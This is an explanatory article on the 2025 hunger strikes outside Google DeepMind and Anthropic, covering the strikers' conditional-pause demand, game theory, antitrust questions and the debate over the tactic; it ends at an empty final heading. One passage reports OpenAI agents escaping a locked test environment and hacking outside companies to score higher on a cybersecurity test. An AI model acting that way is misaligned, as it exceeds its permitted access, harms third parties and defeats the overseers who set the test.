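# The September 2025 hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London

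## The protesters and the course of the fast

In September 2025 two men began a hunger strike outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, one of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Michaël Trazzi, a French film-maker who had worked in AI safety research, began on about 5 September, and Denys Sheremet joined him a day or two later. They wanted Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, to promise publicly that DeepMind would halt its most advanced work if every other major AI company agreed to do the same. Trazzi fasted for about seven days and Sheremet for sixteen. Hassabis did not answer either of them in that time.

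### Google DeepMind and the statement Hassabis signed

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014, and it now belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Its researchers became widely known for AlphaGo, which beat leading players at the board game Go, and later for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. By 2025 DeepMind employed roughly 6,000 people and was developing Gemini, a family of general-purpose models that compete with OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

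Gemini made DeepMind a developer of frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. As the field advances, a frontier model of 2025 may no longer be one a year later. Few firms can afford to build them. In 2025 the major AI companies were chiefly Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and the leading Chinese developers.

These companies are racing to build what is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions vary. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, a Business Insider essay based on a conversation with him on his fourth day without food, Trazzi (2025) says AGI usually means AI that can do any economically valuable task a human can. In *Inside the AI resistance*, a magazine account of the activists, Morgan (2026) describes it as AI as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A system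 might meet one definition before the other, since Trazzi's is about the work it could take over and Morgan's is about the range of its thinking.

Hassabis had already signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published it on 30 May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some critics suspected the companies of seeking publicity or hoping to shape future regulation.

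The sentence commits its signatories to very little, since it includes no pause and no limit on what anyone may build. But because Hassabis had signed it, the strikers did not have to argue that the head of DeepMind took the danger seriously. Of the opening statements by Sheremet, Trazzi and Reichstadter, only Sheremet's names Hassabis as a signatory.

### The strikers

Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, started the protests on Monday 1 September, when he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a hunger strike that, according to Morgan, lasted 30 days. Trazzi presented his strike as support for Reichstadter's. He mentioned Reichstadter in the second sentence of his opening statement, before making any demand of DeepMind. Remmelt (2025) reposted the statement on the discussion forum LessWrong in *Hunger strike #2, this time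 in front of DeepMind*.

Reichstadter told a reporter for Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* that the two protests had not been coordinated. But Trazzi wrote during the fast that he did not think he would have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter, and he reused much of Reichstadter's text, including the declaration of an emergency, the appeal to "management, directors and employees", and the call on them to do everything in their power to stop the race. Trazzi added his own request for the conditional promise from Hassabis, whereas Reichstadter had simply asked Anthropic to stop.

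The two men had different backgrounds, and Reichstadter's was in civil disobedience. In 2022 he fasted for about two weeks outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County over climate change, and a couple of months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He later helped found Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on AGI and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices to press for one. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) introduced him as the group's founder, but Morgan found that he had left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, so he was fasting independently.

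Trazzi, 29, had a background much closer to that of the people he was protesting against. He studied computer science and artificial intelligence in Paris because, he said, he wanted to work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. He then did safety research at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale threats to humanity. The institute no longer exists, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls the final report on its work an epitaph.

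Trazzi also worked as a software engineer before he moved into media. On his podcast, The Inside View, he aimed to have guests explain their detailed reasoning about existential risk from AI, the risk that it could cause human extinction or something comparably final. One guest was David Krueger, the researcher who first proposed the one-sentence statement that Hassabis signed. Trazzi later made films, and the projects he lists on Manifund, a website for funding such work, include a documentary on SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and an attempt to reach ten million people through a TikTok channel on AI safety.

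Given this history, the hunger strike was a bigger departure for Trazzi than for Reichstadter. As Morgan observes, people in AI safety have traditionally worked from the inside, with laboratories and think tanks, and have worried about whether others would take them seriously. Trazzi had friends at DeepMind. By fasting outside its office, he risked some of his standing with them and others in the field, but he was also addressing people who might listen to him.

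In his Business Insider essay, Trazzi wrote that he did not think the models of the day, which included DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could directly cause catastrophic damage. He feared what would happen once AI could automate its own research and development, because such a system might build ever more powerful successors without human oversight. One of them might be far better than any person at engineering viruses. He thought it more likely than not that AI would reach that stage before 2030. The "emergency" in his opening statement therefore referred to the pace and direction of AI development rather than the danger from existing models.

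Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to take part. His statement repeats Trazzi's request to Hassabis word for word, but the argument leading up to it is partly his own and is more about candour than technology. He wrote that everyone who realises there is an emergency has a responsibility to tell the public, and that nobody can expect a community to act appropriately if those who see the danger will not even call it an emergency. He planned to stay for "one to three weeks unless Google acts", whereas Reichstadter had set no time limit and said he would remain until Amodei agreed to meet him.

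### From 5 to 22 September

DeepMind's offices are in Pancras Square, beside King's Cross station. An early photograph in Business Insider shows a man sitting there next to a sign that reads "Hunger strike Day 2 Deepmind stop the AI ...". The sign closely followed Reichstadter's chalkboard in San Francisco, which also gave the number of the day and the name of the company above a demand to stop the race to general intelligence. Reichstadter updated the number as the fast went on.

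| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 September | Reichstadter begins his fast outside Anthropic in San Francisco |
| Friday 5 September | Trazzi posts his opening statement from outside DeepMind in London |
| 6 or 7 September | Sheremet joins Trazzi |
| Thursday 11 September | Trazzi announces that he has stopped |
| Saturday 13 September | Sheremet and Reichstadter speak by video |
| Monday 22 September | Sheremet stops |
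| About 30 September | Reichstadter stops, after 30 days |

Some of these dates are inferred. Remmelt's copy of Trazzi's statement is dated 6 September, but it links to the original post on X, whose ID number encodes the time of posting, about 10:30 pm London time on Friday 5 September. This fits Business Insider's report from around 8 September, which had Trazzi three days into his protest. It is unclear whether he last ate that Friday or the day before, so this report gives the start as "about" 5 September and the length as "about" seven days. *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, Trazzi's appeal for money to finish a film of the protest, mistakenly places the strike in September 2024. Every report from the time dates from 2025, and the film came out in January 2026, when *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026) announced it as a 22-minute documentary.

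Sheremet probably began his fast on 6 September, sixteen days before 22 September, or on 7 September if the last day counts as one of the sixteen. The SF Standard's report *Hunger strikers in SF and London* supports this, as it put his start six days before a weekend that began on Friday 12 September. It also says he began "with Trazzi", but that wording is probably loose. Trazzi's opening statement mentions no companion in London, and Business Insider's first report counted only two hunger strikers in the world, Trazzi and Reichstadter. Futurism reported two demonstrators outside DeepMind by 9 September, Reichstadter's ninth day.

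The two fasted side by side for less than a week. A few days in, Trazzi wrote that he was monitoring his health and that medics at King's Cross were willing to help quickly if anything went wrong. On Thursday 11 September he wrote on X, "My hunger strike ends now, but the movement continues", and added that Reichstadter and Sheremet were still on strike.

Accounts of what happened to Trazzi differ. The SF Standard, summarising his announcement, reported that he fainted once and that two doctors recommended he stop. The Verge, a technology news site, reported that he nearly fainted twice and consulted one doctor. The Standard's account is more trustworthy on the number of doctors because its reporter was working from Trazzi's own post within a day or two of its appearance. It is less certain whether he lost consciousness, since a journalist condensing a post could more easily turn "nearly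 fainted" into "fainted" than the reverse. Both outlets agree that he felt faint, took medical advice and gave up the fast after about a week.

On the Friday afternoon, a Standard reporter visited Reichstadter in San Francisco. He had been expecting a video call with Trazzi, and he told the reporter that Trazzi had suspended the strike. The next day Reichstadter had a call with Sheremet instead, with a Standard reporter present. They compared their methods of getting AI executives' attention and consoled each other. Reichstadter, nearly two weeks into his own fast, retold the story of Sodom, in which Abraham bargains with God to spare the city if it holds ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Before the call ended, Sheremet told him to keep it up.

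Sheremet continued for nine more days, ending his strike on Monday 22 September after what the announcement called "16 days with zero calories". He had given himself one to three weeks at the outset and would have stopped sooner if Google had acted, but it had not. Reichstadter continued alone for roughly another week and also finished without a response from the company he was sitting outside.

Later summaries have blurred this sequence. Decrypt, a technology news site, has reported that Trazzi stopped in the same week as Sheremet and, elsewhere, that he fasted for several weeks. Neither can be right, because Trazzi's announcement came eleven days before Sheremet's, and the Standard reported it while Sheremet, who fasted for longer, was still on hunger strike. The confusion most likely arose because Trazzi remained the public face of the protest. He led it, made the film about it, and in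 2026 went on to lead the campaign Stop the AI Race. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes the campaign's July march through San Francisco from among the marchers.

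## What the strikers asked Hassabis to promise

Trazzi's request to Hassabis was a single sentence, but its wording varied. In the opening statement that Remmelt reposted, he asked Hassabis to "publicly state that DeepMind will halt the development of frontier AI models" on condition that "all the other major AI companies agree to do so". This is a conditional pause. In his Business Insider essay, Trazzi ruled out a unilateral pause, in which one company halts regardless of what its rivals do, and described the aim as coordination.

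Writers on AI policy sometimes also call a pause conditional if it begins when a model fails a safety test. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes such a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that shows dangerous capabilities and other developers then stop work on similar ones. The demand on DeepMind involved no test, and whether the company had to halt would depend only on its rivals.

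### Development and releases

The request changed when Trazzi spoke to reporters a few days into the fast. He told Business Insider he wanted Hassabis to say that he "would not release any more frontier models" if the other labs also stopped, and in his essay he again asked for a commitment about releases. Such a promise would have let DeepMind go on designing, training and testing more capable models, provided it didn't let outsiders use them.

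This gap is awkward because a company could use the self-improving AI that Trazzi feared in its own work without ever selling it. To show how fast events might move, he pointed to "AI 2027", a widely discussed scenario in which the United States and China race to build AGI. Trazzi forecast self-improving AI before 2030, and people inside the industry have since made similar forecasts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful, so Clark's estimate is hardly independent confirmation, but it does suggest that Trazzi's date was not eccentric.

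A halt on releases would not have covered two incidents in 2026, neither of which depended on a product launch. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counts both among the events that turned people at the AI companies towards a slowdown.

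The release version is easier to verify, because anyone can see whether a company has put out a new model, while a company can hide a training run. But Trazzi probably did not mean to ask for less. He quoted his original sentence about development when replying to a critic on LessWrong during the fast, and in 2026 his campaign again focused on development.

The versions also differ in when DeepMind would act. Under the opening statement, it would halt once its rivals *agreed* to halt, and under the version Trazzi gave reporters, it would hold back once they *stopped*. If every company promised to stop if the rest stopped, they could all keep that promise by stopping together, but also by carrying on, because nobody would have stopped. Somebody would still have to turn the promises into an agreement with a starting date.

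The letter to Hassabis came closer to a plan because it covered companies "in the West and China" and added a second step, in which governments would enforce an international agreement.

### What the promise left undefined

None of these texts lists the companies that count as major. The letter is clear about where the companies are, but not about how large or advanced they have to be. In his essay, Trazzi named only DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that "real restraint" would become possible if their leaders all committed. Some people worried about AI would have accepted commitments from just those three. On a LessWrong page kept by Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, one commenter guessed that a halt by these companies alone might delay AGI by five to ten years, because everyone else was either following their lead or making no progress. That guess has become less plausible,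 as Axios was reporting by July 2026 that Chinese models whose weights anyone can download were closing the gap.

Including more companies makes a halt more effective but harder to trigger, because requiring all of them to agree gives each a veto. As an illustration, if DeepMind had five major rivals and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree is about 59%. At 70% each, it is about 17%. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that, leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk publicly backed a slowdown in September 2026, so Giansiracusa was too sure about what Musk would say, though stating support for a slowdown is much less than halting.

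The word "frontier" is also unclear, because the frontier moves. If the leading companies stopped, a ban on models beyond the frontier would still let a company a year behind train a model as good as theirs, but a ban on models at the frontier would not. The strikers did not say how long the halt should last, what would end it, or who would check that the companies had stopped.

Earlier and later proposals specify some of these missing details. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months. Alistair, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes its terms: the pause would be "public and verifiable" and cover training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. *Could Frontier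 AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for employees instead of companies. Each signatory would stop work on advancing AI for at least *K* months once at least *N* employees at every frontier lab had signed. The values of *N* and *K* remain open.

A precise demand achieves little on its own, however. The 2023 letter specified a threshold and a minimum length for the pause and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but as Felstead notes, no lab paused. None could be confident that the others would follow.

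Trazzi's later wordings partly address this. In March 2026 his campaign, Stop the AI Race, asked chief executives whether they would halt work on new frontier models once all their major rivals worldwide "credibly" did so too. By July the request covered "more powerful models" and every other major AI company "(and China)" (Trazzi, 2026, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*). "Credibly" implies that someone has to check, and "more powerful" suggests that companies could keep what they already have, but neither version set a time limit or provided for an inspector.

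Anthropic came nearest of the companies to stating what the strikers had asked for, but it also attached the most conditions. In a June 2026 essay, it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed to verify a halt and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Trazzi objected that a company which "expects" to do something has not committed to doing it. He was right about the wording, but his own demand left much the same questions about the terms of a pause unanswered.

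Leaving these questions unanswered had some merit. Hassabis could have made the promise in one sentence, without first negotiating a treaty, and the public could have understood it. Sloan joined the July 2026 march largely because the campaign's demand was simple, clear and conceivably achievable. A demand with a compute threshold and an inspection regime would have been more complete, but it would also have given a reluctant executive many more details to dispute.

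### Why Reichstadter asked for more

Reichstadter's demands of Anthropic were unconditional. The SF Standard mistakenly reported that he, like Trazzi, was asking for a halt if other companies paused. In his statement, he called on Anthropic's managers and staff to "immediately stop their reckless actions". He told the Standard he had three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He did not oppose all AI, and told Business Insider that "very limited systems" could do great things without the same risks.

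The two demands rest on different views of responsibility. Reichstadter believes a company that endangers people should stop, whatever its competitors do. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and no ally of the protesters, made a similar point in July 2026 about AI company staff and leaders who wanted a coordinated slowdown. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes him as writing, "They could just stop." Trazzi's demand does not hold DeepMind to this standard, because it accepts that the company may keep racing for as long as anyone else does.

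The usual answer to Reichstadter is that one company stopping alone would not work. Anthropic wrote that a company could pause unilaterally right away, but that this would mostly change which company leads, and everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. A commenter on Samin's page argued instead that if a company closed a business worth billions because it feared causing human extinction, the news would frighten the public and its rivals' employees into taking the danger seriously. No frontier developer has tried this, so there is no direct evidence either way.

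### An illustration with two labs

A simple game shows what a conditional promise can do. Two labs, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. A lab scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both pause, 2 if both race and 1 if it pauses alone. These scores are invented and represent how good each outcome is for the lab overall. A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
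| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies.

Now suppose A promises to pause if B does. If B races, the promise doesn't take effect and A scores 2, as before. If B pauses and both labs keep their word, A scores 3. So A gives up almost nothing by making the promise. The promise can also change B's choice. If B believes the promise, it can expect 2 from racing and 3 from pausing, so it should pause.

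But B has little reason to believe A's promise. Once B has paused, A can raise its own score from 3 to 4 by breaking the promise, which leaves B with 1. The promise therefore has to bind A with a penalty that outweighs the gain of 1, and someone has to be able to catch A cheating. If the chance of detection is one half, the penalty has to be worth more than 2, and if the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough. It therefore matters that training runs are, in Anthropic's words, "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

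The incentives change if the 4 and the 3 are swapped, so that a lab scores 4 when both labs pause and 3 when it races alone.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to pause if B pauses and to race if B races, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If *q* is the probability that B will pause, A's average score is 1 + 3*q* from pausing and 2 + *q* from racing, so A should pause whenever *q* is more than one half. In the first game A should race at every value of *q*, but here a public assurance from B can be enough, without penalties or inspectors, if it persuades A that B is more likely than not to pause. The assurance may fail to persuade A, because a lab that secretly means to race scores 3 instead of 2 if the other pauses, and so has a reason to give the same assurance.

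Trazzi seems to have had something like the second game in mind. He told Business Insider that global coordination around a pause would follow "if enough of those leaders say it publicly". That makes sense if the chief executives believe that winning the race could kill everyone, because they would then prefer a shared halt to winning. Hassabis had signed a statement about extinction. But an executive can fear AI in general and still trust his own company with it. Felstead suggests that each lab may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, which puts the labs back in the first game.

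### Whether the companies could halt without governments

Samin shared the strikers' fears but thought they were asking for the wrong thing. In the exchange with Trazzi on LessWrong during the fast, he wrote that it was "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other major companies would agree to halt unless the US government told them to. If so, Hassabis's promise would never take effect and would be useful only as a statement of DeepMind's position. Samin suggested that the strikers should want the companies to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China stopped its own developers too.

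Another commenter replied that this was the demand's strength. Because the other companies would not agree, DeepMind could accept it and lose little, or even benefit, and campaigners for a pause would have a major publicity win. The commenter was sceptical of hunger strikes but called the demand a very smart move. This is a fair defence of the demand as a campaigning tool, but the commenter accepts Samin's premise that the promise would probably never stop any development.

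The strikers have a better answer in the letter to Hassabis, which already included government enforcement as its second step. On this reading, Samin and the strikers disagreed mainly about the order of the steps. A public promise might also make government enforcement easier, since a company that had said it would halt if everyone else did would have little reason to object to a law requiring everyone to halt.

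Later events mostly support Samin's order. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, and signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to experts, the labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown and bind every company at once. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis proposed a US body that same month that could coordinate a slowdown. Government involvement does not remove the problem of China, though. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, asked what reason China would have to wait if American labs slowed themselves down, and a purely American law would not give it one.

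Competition law gives another reason to involve governments. Felstead explains that in the United States, a lab that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because the main antitrust provision, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies to agreements. A formal pact between competitors to stop developing products is much riskier. Courts may treat it as a restriction of output, which is ordinarily illegal whatever the reasons for it. The Supreme Court has already rejected an engineering association's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. Commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold, but they would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. If Congress ordered the companies to stop, most of this problem would disappear.

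Making the promise may also carry more risk than the two-lab game suggests. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Much of their case rests on public statements in support of slowing down that the companies' leaders, including Hassabis, made on a single day. The plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company deciding to do so on its own. Trazzi's wording doesn't fit clearly into either category, because Hassabis would have been speaking for DeepMind alone while making its halt depend on an agreement by everyone else.

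## How the fast was meant to work and what response it drew

Trazzi's theory of change, his account of how the protest was supposed to lead to a pause, depended on Hassabis and other chief executives making the promise in public. The fast alone did not oblige them to make it, so it had to influence them in some other way. The strikers could press Hassabis directly, reach him through the newspapers, win over his employees, or draw more protesters to DeepMind's office.

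### Pressure on Hassabis

Some hunger strikers threaten to come to serious harm unless the other side gives way, and count on the public to blame the other side if it doesn't. A fast can also signal sincerity, because only someone who believed in the cause would go through with something so unpleasant.

The London fast was never much of a threat. Sheremet had announced that he would stay for three weeks at most. An acquaintance who spoke to Trazzi before he began later wrote on LessWrong that he had told Trazzi DeepMind should ignore him if he was not willing to die, and should still ignore him if he did die, which would make the world worse because he could do more good alive. The acquaintance didn't explain why DeepMind should ignore him, but the usual reason in game theory is that giving in to one such threat invites others. The acquaintance did not expect Trazzi to do himself serious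 harm, and thought nobody else did either.

The fast could then work only as a signal, which Hassabis could disregard. The strikers published their letter to him and had an intermediary pass it on. He did not reply, and Google would not tell The Verge why. The SF Standard reported that Reichstadter had left a letter for Amodei with the security guard in Anthropic's San Francisco lobby. He heard nothing either.

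Amanda Carl Pratt, DeepMind's communications director, told The Verge in a statement that people would hold different views about a fast-moving technology, that DeepMind believed AI could advance science and improve lives, and that safety and responsible governance had always been priorities. She did not mention the demand for a conditional pause, and her statement was general enough to answer almost any criticism of AI. Morgan later wrote that Anthropic and DeepMind did not respond, which overlooks Pratt's statement but is right about the demand.

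One LessWrong commenter thought the strikers needed a public reply from only one chief executive, because if Hassabis or Amodei replied, the other would look villainous for staying silent. Samin, the campaigner who had objected to the demand itself, doubted that a reply from Hassabis would hurt Amodei much. He conceded that it might lead a journalist to put the question to Amodei, who could then no longer plausibly ignore it. Neither man replied during the fast.

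### What the press reported

Trazzi had more success with journalists. A few days in, he told Samin that Business Insider had already published two pieces and that he had given three interviews in 24 hours. Other outlets soon covered the strike. On the technology site TechSpot, midian182 retold the story in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, using Business Insider's interview as a source, so part of the apparent spread was the same reporting repeated. In India, The Hans India published *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind*.

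The press reported the condition in the demand less clearly. Business Insider quoted Trazzi's one-sentence request in full, but its summary at the top of the article had both men "demanding AI companies halt AI development". The SF Standard's headline had the strikers "calling for an end to AI", and The Hans India wrote of an immediate pause. Someone who read only the top of these stories would have thought Trazzi was asking DeepMind to stop on its own, which he had expressly said he was not doing.

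*Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley*, a blog post by Murrell (2025), quotes at length from a Telegraph article headlined "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google". The article was more sympathetic to the strikers than its headline. Its writer, Matthew Field, pointed out that Hassabis and Altman had both signed the statement on extinction and had since moved to invest hundreds of billions in new models. The strikers made a similar complaint. Field also wrote that AI leaders had actively encouraged such fears, which a sceptical reader could take as a reason to discount the fears.

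Murrell was such a reader. After describing the strikes, Murrell writes that experts are sceptical about AI wiping out humanity, and suggests that job losses, surveillance and deepfakes might be better things to protest about. This is only one blogger's response, but the fast had caught Murrell's attention without making the case about extinction any more convincing, which is what Samin had warned of.

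### Conversations outside the office

Sitting in Pancras Square also brought Trazzi into contact with DeepMind's staff. He wrote during the fast that "all kinds of people on the street" had supported him, including employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony. According to a LessWrong commenter, he also posted on X about talking to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and seemed vaguely sympathetic. The Verge published his account of an employee who thought AI would more likely than not cause human extinction.

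All of this comes from Trazzi himself. There is no particular reason to think he made any of it up, but people tend to be kind to a man who has not eaten for days, and he had a strong motive to interpret their kindness as agreement.

The commenter who mentioned Silver counted these conversations in Trazzi's favour and said they had gone better than expected. Samin was less impressed. He wrote that some people at DeepMind already put the chance of catastrophe higher than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that advanced AI will kill everyone, so he found their sympathy unsurprising. He wanted to know whether they would do anything differently, and the most he could imagine was that some might mention the strike to colleagues.

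The employee in The Verge's account somewhat supports him, since someone who expects extinction and works at an AI company anyway has already heard the warnings. A protest outside the office might still help such a person by making the subject easier to raise at work. But Trazzi's accounts describe only what employees felt, and staff would have to act on those feelings to put pressure on a chief executive.

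### Drawing in other activists

Trazzi told the same acquaintance that if he went on hunger strike, other people might too. The acquaintance, who disliked the plan, granted that this had happened, because Sheremet joined Trazzi. Wilkins, in the Futurism article *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, treated the London fast as an early result of Reichstadter's efforts to mobilise people. In San Francisco, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had met Reichstadter about three months earlier, told The SF Standard that she might begin her own fast. Others have since gone on hunger strike, including Elliot Callender, whose fast outside Anthropic reached its tenth day on 2 December 2026 (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

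Recruiting more strikers does not resolve the dilemma the acquaintance posed. Another commenter argued that if the newcomers are not willing to die either, DeepMind can ignore them too, and if they are, Trazzi has drawn them into a greater risk than he would take himself. This is a good objection to a strike meant as a threat, but it has less force if the aim is to build a movement, where numbers matter in their own right. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* places hunger strikes within a wider attempt to build one.

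In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, Reichstadter cites as his model the 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, where the authorities arrested 5,000 schoolchildren who had marched. He credits the march with changing how the whole country saw segregation and leading directly to the Civil Rights Act. Birmingham had thousands of marchers and an established national movement behind them, and the city's own response did a great deal to turn opinion. The AI protests lacked these advantages, and two men sitting quietly beside an office did not force DeepMind to respond.

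### The argument over hunger strikes

Samin's objection went beyond this demand. He wrote that a hunger strike can be very powerful when it has a just demand, a target who will either give in or look like a villain for refusing, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a cause the public already regards as legitimate. He did not think the strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind met this standard. He called them "vibe-protesting", meaning that the strikers felt powerless and chose something that felt proportionate to their fear.

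Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter, and Samin agreed. Trazzi said he did not feel powerless. He had thought at length about whether the protest would do good, and found it empowering to say openly what he believed DeepMind should do. He also denied casting Hassabis as a villain. He considered his request reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety, and thought DeepMind might well agree to it.

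Samin answered that a hunger strike is the wrong tactic for anyone who does not want to make the target look like a villain. Another reader asked whether every protest implies that somebody is doing wrong. Samin replied that most protesters attack a decision, while a hunger striker makes the other side look cruel for letting a person suffer. If he is right, Trazzi's courtesy towards Hassabis weakened the fast by removing much of the embarrassment that silence might have caused. But it probably made employees at the door more willing to stop and talk than they would have been with someone denouncing their boss.

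They also disagreed about danger. Trazzi wrote that the strike was "relatively safe" at the length it had reached, though he was happy to be proven wrong. He ended his strike within days, on medical advice. Samin, whose concern went beyond Trazzi's health, wanted people in the movement to assume that anyone who decides to risk their life for the cause has probably miscalculated.

One commenter thought it was easy to calculate whether a striker should risk death. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in eight billion saves one life on average, the same number a striker risks. But this argument works only if the fast lowers the risk of extinction. If it makes the public take the subject less seriously, the striker loses their life and leaves everyone else slightly worse off. Another reader replied that so many people had martyred themselves uselessly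 that a flat rule against it was wiser than a calculation, and feared that suicidal people would use the argument to justify dying when they needed help. Neither London striker proposed to die, so this exchange is more relevant to what others might learn from them than to what they did.

The harshest criticism came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing about Reichstadter's strike. The commenter thought the strike could not work through coercion and was highly unlikely to work through publicity, because AI safety was not "on the verge of public salience" and Anthropic was not even the most famous company to protest against. They expected the strike to impress mostly people who already agreed, and thought it might encourage some of them to copy it. They considered it closer to delusional self-harm than to legitimate protest, and reported the post to the forum's moderators.

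The commenter's prediction about publicity looked too pessimistic within days, and the one about salience did within a year. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in September 2026. It attributes the surge to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and to chief executives who then called for a slowdown. The subject was closer to getting wide public attention than the commenter believed, but the surge began with an insider's resignation, a year after the hunger strikes.

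Research on protest doesn't settle whether a hunger strike like this one works. Another forum member had reviewed the evidence on large non-violent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, but thought the finding might not apply to hunger strikes because they are so different. This fast also involved only two people, while the studies looked at mass marches.

Several defenders said the critics were judging the fast by the wrong goal. One wrote that hunger strikes aim for publicity and symbolism rather than immediate material gains. Another wanted to bring extinction risk into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can raise in public without seeming absurd, and thought an unusual protest could have the most effect when few others were trying it. Samin replied that attention is a bad goal in itself, because crackpots get attention too. He would rather the public heard that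 scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why.

Trazzi sometimes described the fast in symbolic terms. He told Business Insider that people's actions did not match the gravity of what they were discussing, and that the strike was "about aligning actions with beliefs". A fast with that purpose succeeds on its first day, whatever Hassabis does. But Trazzi had also asked Hassabis for a specific promise, and the symbolism could help secure it only through the pressure it created.

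### The documentary's claims

Trazzi had offered to return to the argument at the end of the year. Samin asked him to post predictions in advance, and another reader set an email reminder for 20 December. Trazzi followed up on 8 January 2026, when he released his documentary and called it his best answer to Samin on why he had fasted and what the main impact had been.

The film premiered that evening at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, with Trazzi and Reichstadter there to take questions. A small team from the venue, including Trazzi, had spent three months making it. Mox's event page lists what the protest had achieved, and some of these claims can be checked.

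| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The protest lasted more than 30 days | Reichstadter fasted for 30 days in San Francisco. In London, about 17 days passed between Trazzi's start and Sheremet's finish. |
| It drew international media attention | The Verge and The Telegraph covered it, as did Business Insider. The page also names Sky News and Le Monde but does not describe their coverage. |
| DeepMind employees supported it | Trazzi reported this himself. The page gives no names or numbers. |
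| It "forced a public response" from DeepMind | Pratt gave The Verge a statement that did not address the demand. |

The claim about media attention is the best supported. The claim that the fast "forced" a response from DeepMind is true in a narrow sense, since Pratt would have had nothing to comment on without the fast. But communications directors routinely answer reporters' questions, and "forced" suggests that the company made some concession.

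## What Hassabis said afterwards and whether it met the demand

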